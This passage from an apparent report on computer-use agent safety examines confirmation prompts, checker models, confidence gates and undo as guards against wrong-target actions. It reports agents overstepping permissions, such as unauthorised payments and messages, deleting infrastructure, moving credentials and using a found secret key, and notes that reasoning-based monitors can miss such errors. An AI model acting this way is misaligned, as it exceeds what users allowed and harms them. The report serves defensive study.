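OpenAI's agents have asked for confirmation at about the same rate ever since. OpenAI (2025) reported a rate of 94% for a version of Operator built on its o3 model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 91%, which the company considers an underestimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026. All three documents give rates between 98% and 100% for financial transactions. These figures don't show how often the user catches a mistake.

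OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project software, and included ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files or records. Each task could be done safely. The table shows how often the models caused each type of unintended outcome, first without and then with a policy that told them when to ask for confirmation.

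| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The policy reduced unintended outcomes by 57% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12% for GPT-6 Astra, both much less than the 90% for Operator. The figures aren't directly comparable, because these tasks were designed to cause trouble and the outcomes include errors other than wrong targets, such as sharing the right file with too many people. But they suggest that confirmation helps less when a model is already careful.

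Asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised transactions far more than it reduced data disclosures. A purchase usually has one obvious final step to ask at, whereas an agent can disclose data by typing it into an ordinary form.

Astra had more trouble when it had to keep several tasks apart. OpenAI tested it in "dots", agents that run continuously and take on one task after another, often with different permissions for each. Moderate violations of what the user had allowed, such as carrying information into an unrelated task, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations. Some of these errors resemble binding errors, because the agent has to match each permission to the right task, but Astra may also have misjudged what the user would accept.

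### What incident reports can show

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI acknowledges that the new models go beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. NeuralTrust, a security company, says GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised actions included deleting infrastructure and moving credentials. An agent might delete a server it shouldn't because it confused two servers, or because it identified the server correctly but treated the deletion as permitted. Only the first is a binding error, and better perception would not prevent the second.

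OpenAI also had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past internal coding tasks, with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged 34 of these runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the four examples OpenAI describes, the agent overstepped its permissions, for instance by using a secret key it found in a running service. It did not confuse one target with another in any of them.

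This is only weak evidence that confusion is rare, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. A model that mistakes Apex's button for Acme's may still write sensible reasoning about paying Acme. To find binding errors, a monitor would have to compare the instruction with the record that changed.

### What a confirmation has to show

A confirmation stops a wrong-target action only if the agent asks, the request reveals the real target, and the user notices the problem:

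P(stopped) = P(asks) × P(shows the real target) × P(user notices).

Suppose the agent asks 93% of the time and the user notices 90% of the errors that are visible. If every request shows the real target, confirmation stops 84% of wrong-target actions. If only half do, it stops 42%. (Only the 93% comes from a test; the other figures are illustrations.)

The second factor matters most for binding errors. If the agent asks only "Shall I pay Acme?", the user will agree and the money will still go to Apex.

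It helps if the agent waits to ask for confirmation until the software itself shows the target. If "Pay" opens a form with the payee's name and the amount, the request can include that form, so the user sees "Apex" and "$4,200". In one of the sample requests in Operator's card, the agent asks whether to send an email it has drafted, and a screenshot shows the draft. A user who looks at the recipient's address can catch an error that the agent's own summary would hide. If "Pay" sends the money immediately, the request should instead include the whole table row, with the chosen button marked.

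Tenten, a site for software developers, likewise recommends that requests for approval show the target, the scope of the action and the expected change. A program should take these details from the software's records, because a model that writes them itself may repeat its error.

OpenAI also required users to watch Operator on sensitive sites such as email, and paused the agent when the user left the page. Watching lets a user see the actual click, but a click on the wrong row lasts an instant and looks much like a click on the right one.

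### A second model as checker

Instead of a person, a second model can check each action before the agent carries it out. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes:

P(error gets through) = P(agent is wrong) × P(checker misses it, given that the agent is wrong).

Suppose an agent chooses the wrong target in 40 of 1,000 actions. If a checker misses 10% of these errors regardless of their cause, 4 get through. Now suppose half of the errors involve a distractor that the checker also mistakes for the target 80% of the time. Then 16 of those 20 errors get through, along with 2 of the other 20, for a total of 18 instead of 4. The second case is probably closer to the truth on crowded screens, since different models often click the same wrong element.

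False alarms may also push the agent from a right action to a wrong one. If the checker rejects 5% of the 960 correct actions, it raises 48 false alarms, more than the 36 errors it catches in the better case.

Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested several such checkers in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*. They point out that existing checkers tend to judge the agent's description of its intended action. Such a checker would approve "Click the Pay button for Acme" because the description sounds right, even if the coordinates belong to Apex's button. One existing checker reduced the success rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on web tasks from 30.5% to 22.1%.

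The researchers trained their own checker to look at the click itself. A program draws a red X on the screenshot where the agent is about to click, and the checker first identifies the element under the X. In 30% of the training examples, they also hid the agent's stated intention so that the checker could not rely on it. When they left out the X, another agent's success rate on web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. When they always showed the intention during training, that agent's success rate on phone tasks fell from 51.5% to 47.1%.

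Gemini 3 Flash completed 45.5% of the web tasks with this system, which checks clicks and keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved. Checking clicks accounted for less than half of the gain.

| Added to the agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.0% | 13.5% |
| Check before each action | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Summary of progress | 42.9% | 23.4% |
| Both | 45.5% | 25.3% |

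Once an agent had the summary, checking each action added only about two or three points. For the Qwen agent, the check also increased the average time per step from 8.2 to 15.2 seconds. Lee and colleagues measured task completion, not harm, so a checker that prevented a few harmful mistakes might be more useful than these figures suggest.

Their checker is a smaller model from the same Qwen3-VL family, yet it helped the Qwen agent at least as much as it helped Gemini. A related model can evidently catch many errors if it uses different evidence. For a payment, the text in the form may be better evidence than a screenshot. A simple program could compare the payee in the form with the name in the instruction without repeating the agent's visual errors.

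A second model also reviews some actions by OpenAI's agents. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that on its hardest business scenarios Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about a quarter as many as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Tenten gives the rates as 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. With automatic review, they fell to 4.3% and 1.8%.

The reviewer thus removed about 80% of Sol's unintended outcomes but only 25% of Astra's. We would expect this if the few errors a strong model still makes are also hard for a reviewer to recognise, though at such low rates the difference could partly be chance. OpenAI reports that in tests with dots, the reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised, and examining the same unclear message more closely can't reveal what the user meant.

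### Uncertainty and deferral

An agent can also stop itself when it is unsure. In the confidence gate, each candidate gets a score s between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the instruction. The agent may act only if the best candidate scores high enough and is clearly ahead of the second:

$$s_1>\tau\quad\text{and}\quad s_1-s_2>\delta.$$

Suppose τ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. If the table has two Acme invoices, each might score 0.9. Both pass the first test, but their difference is zero, so the agent asks which one to pay. But if a binding error makes the model confidently pair Acme with the lower button, it might give that button 0.95 and the correct one 0.05. Both conditions then hold, so the agent pays Apex without asking.

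The gate should therefore work best for ambiguous instructions and worst for wrong pairings made with high confidence. The study can't confirm this because it had no visual tasks. Suresh Babu and Indukuri also implemented the gate by prompting the models to compare candidates, and did not test whether a score of 0.9 means being right 90% of the time.

Even accurate scores don't settle when an agent should ask. If q is the chance that the target is wrong, H the harm from acting on it and C the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when

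$$qH>C.$$

If answering a question takes the user half a minute and moving a misfiled document back takes five minutes, the agent should ask when q, the probability that it has the wrong target, is above 10%. If recovering a wrong payment takes ten hours, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. No test described here shows that a model can estimate its own chance of error that precisely, so for payments and deletions, asking every time is safer than relying on the model's confidence.

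A gate that follows this rule would also defer much less often than the one in the study. If an agent only has to find a document, it can show the user all the plausible ones, and a wrong guess wastes a few seconds.

When an agent asks the user to clarify a target, Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend naming the candidates and what distinguishes them, such as Alex Chen from the launch team and Alex Kumar from customer success. The user can then answer with one word. Listing both suppliers with their amounts and button positions also helps with binding errors, because the user may spot a wrong pairing.

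OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some tasks altogether, including banking transactions. In tests, it refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse. Refusal prevents wrong-target actions regardless of their cause, but the user then has to do the task without help.

### Structured data in place of pixels

Many programs describe their controls in a form that screen readers can use. This accessibility data can include each control's name, type, state, place in the hierarchy and supported actions. An agent can use this data to select a control by its identifier and press it directly, which removes the risk of clicking a few pixels off.

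Reading a page's underlying data can also remove the need to bind by sight. If the accounting page exposes its table properly, the data will contain a row with Acme, $420 and a "Pay" button, so the agent can tell from the row, rather than the layout, that the button belongs to Acme. But if the page only arranges text and buttons to look like a table, the data may contain a list of names followed by two identical "Pay" buttons, which leaves the agent with the same binding problem in text.

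*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) presents a tool that gives agents accessibility data where it is available, text read from the screen where it isn't, and the plain screenshot as a last resort. The table shows how many tasks OpenAI's Codex agent completed on a Mac within 100 steps.

| Tasks | Codex alone | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Good accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Poor accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% |
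| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |

The gain was larger where the data was good, as expected if the data itself helps. But the percentages suggest that only 36 tasks had poor data, so the gain there would be two tasks. The tool also has the agent check the result of each action, and the study doesn't separate the effect of these checks from that of the data. It also doesn't report how often the agent acted on the wrong control.

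Liu and colleagues note that accessibility data can be incomplete, out of date or misleading. Even perfect data doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose the right target. The models in the entity-binding study received every record as structured text with its own identifier, and still chose the wrong one in about a quarter of the runs when they had to act.

### Checks after an action, and undo

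After each action, an agent can look at the screen again to check whether the action had the intended effect. This catches a click that did nothing, but it can easily miss a wrong target. If the agent pays Apex by mistake, the page still shows "Payment sent", as the agent expected. To detect the error, the agent has to compare the name on the receipt with the name in the instruction. Similarly, a robot that grasps the wrong bowl passes a check that only measures whether the selected bowl is rising.

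Agents also don't always use what a check shows. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how language models tend to repeat an earlier plan without taking the latest result into account. They suggest making the model write out the last result before it plans the next step. Their paper proposes principles for designing agents and does not measure how much this would help.

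A check is most useful before the last irreversible step. Liu and colleagues' tool splits risky actions into four phases: find the target, draft the action, verify it, and submit it. Opening a payment form is harmless, so if the form shows the wrong supplier, the agent can close it and try again. If a single click both selects the supplier and sends the money, the agent can only discover a mistake after the payment has gone out.

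At that point, the remaining safeguard is the ability to undo the action. Eight of Operator's 13 mistakes were easy to undo, which suggests that reversible software would prevent much of the lasting harm even if agents became no more accurate. For example, bulk removal of labels is hard to repair by hand but easy to repair if the mail program records which messages had which labels. A delay before emails are sent or payments leave the account also gives the user a chance to cancel them.

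Undo works best when it doesn't depend on the agent. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had to complete a difficult task without overwriting changes the user had made in the meantime. According to the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 88%. Each model completed the task correctly and preserved the user's changes in only 44% of cases. Automatic backups protect those changes whether or not the agent notices them.

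Someone also has to notice the mistake while undo is still possible. A payment to the wrong supplier produces no error message, so it looks like a success until Acme asks for its money. A list of completed actions with the actual payee and amount, taken from the accounting software, would let the user spot the error sooner. Undo can't help with an email to the wrong person once that person has read it.
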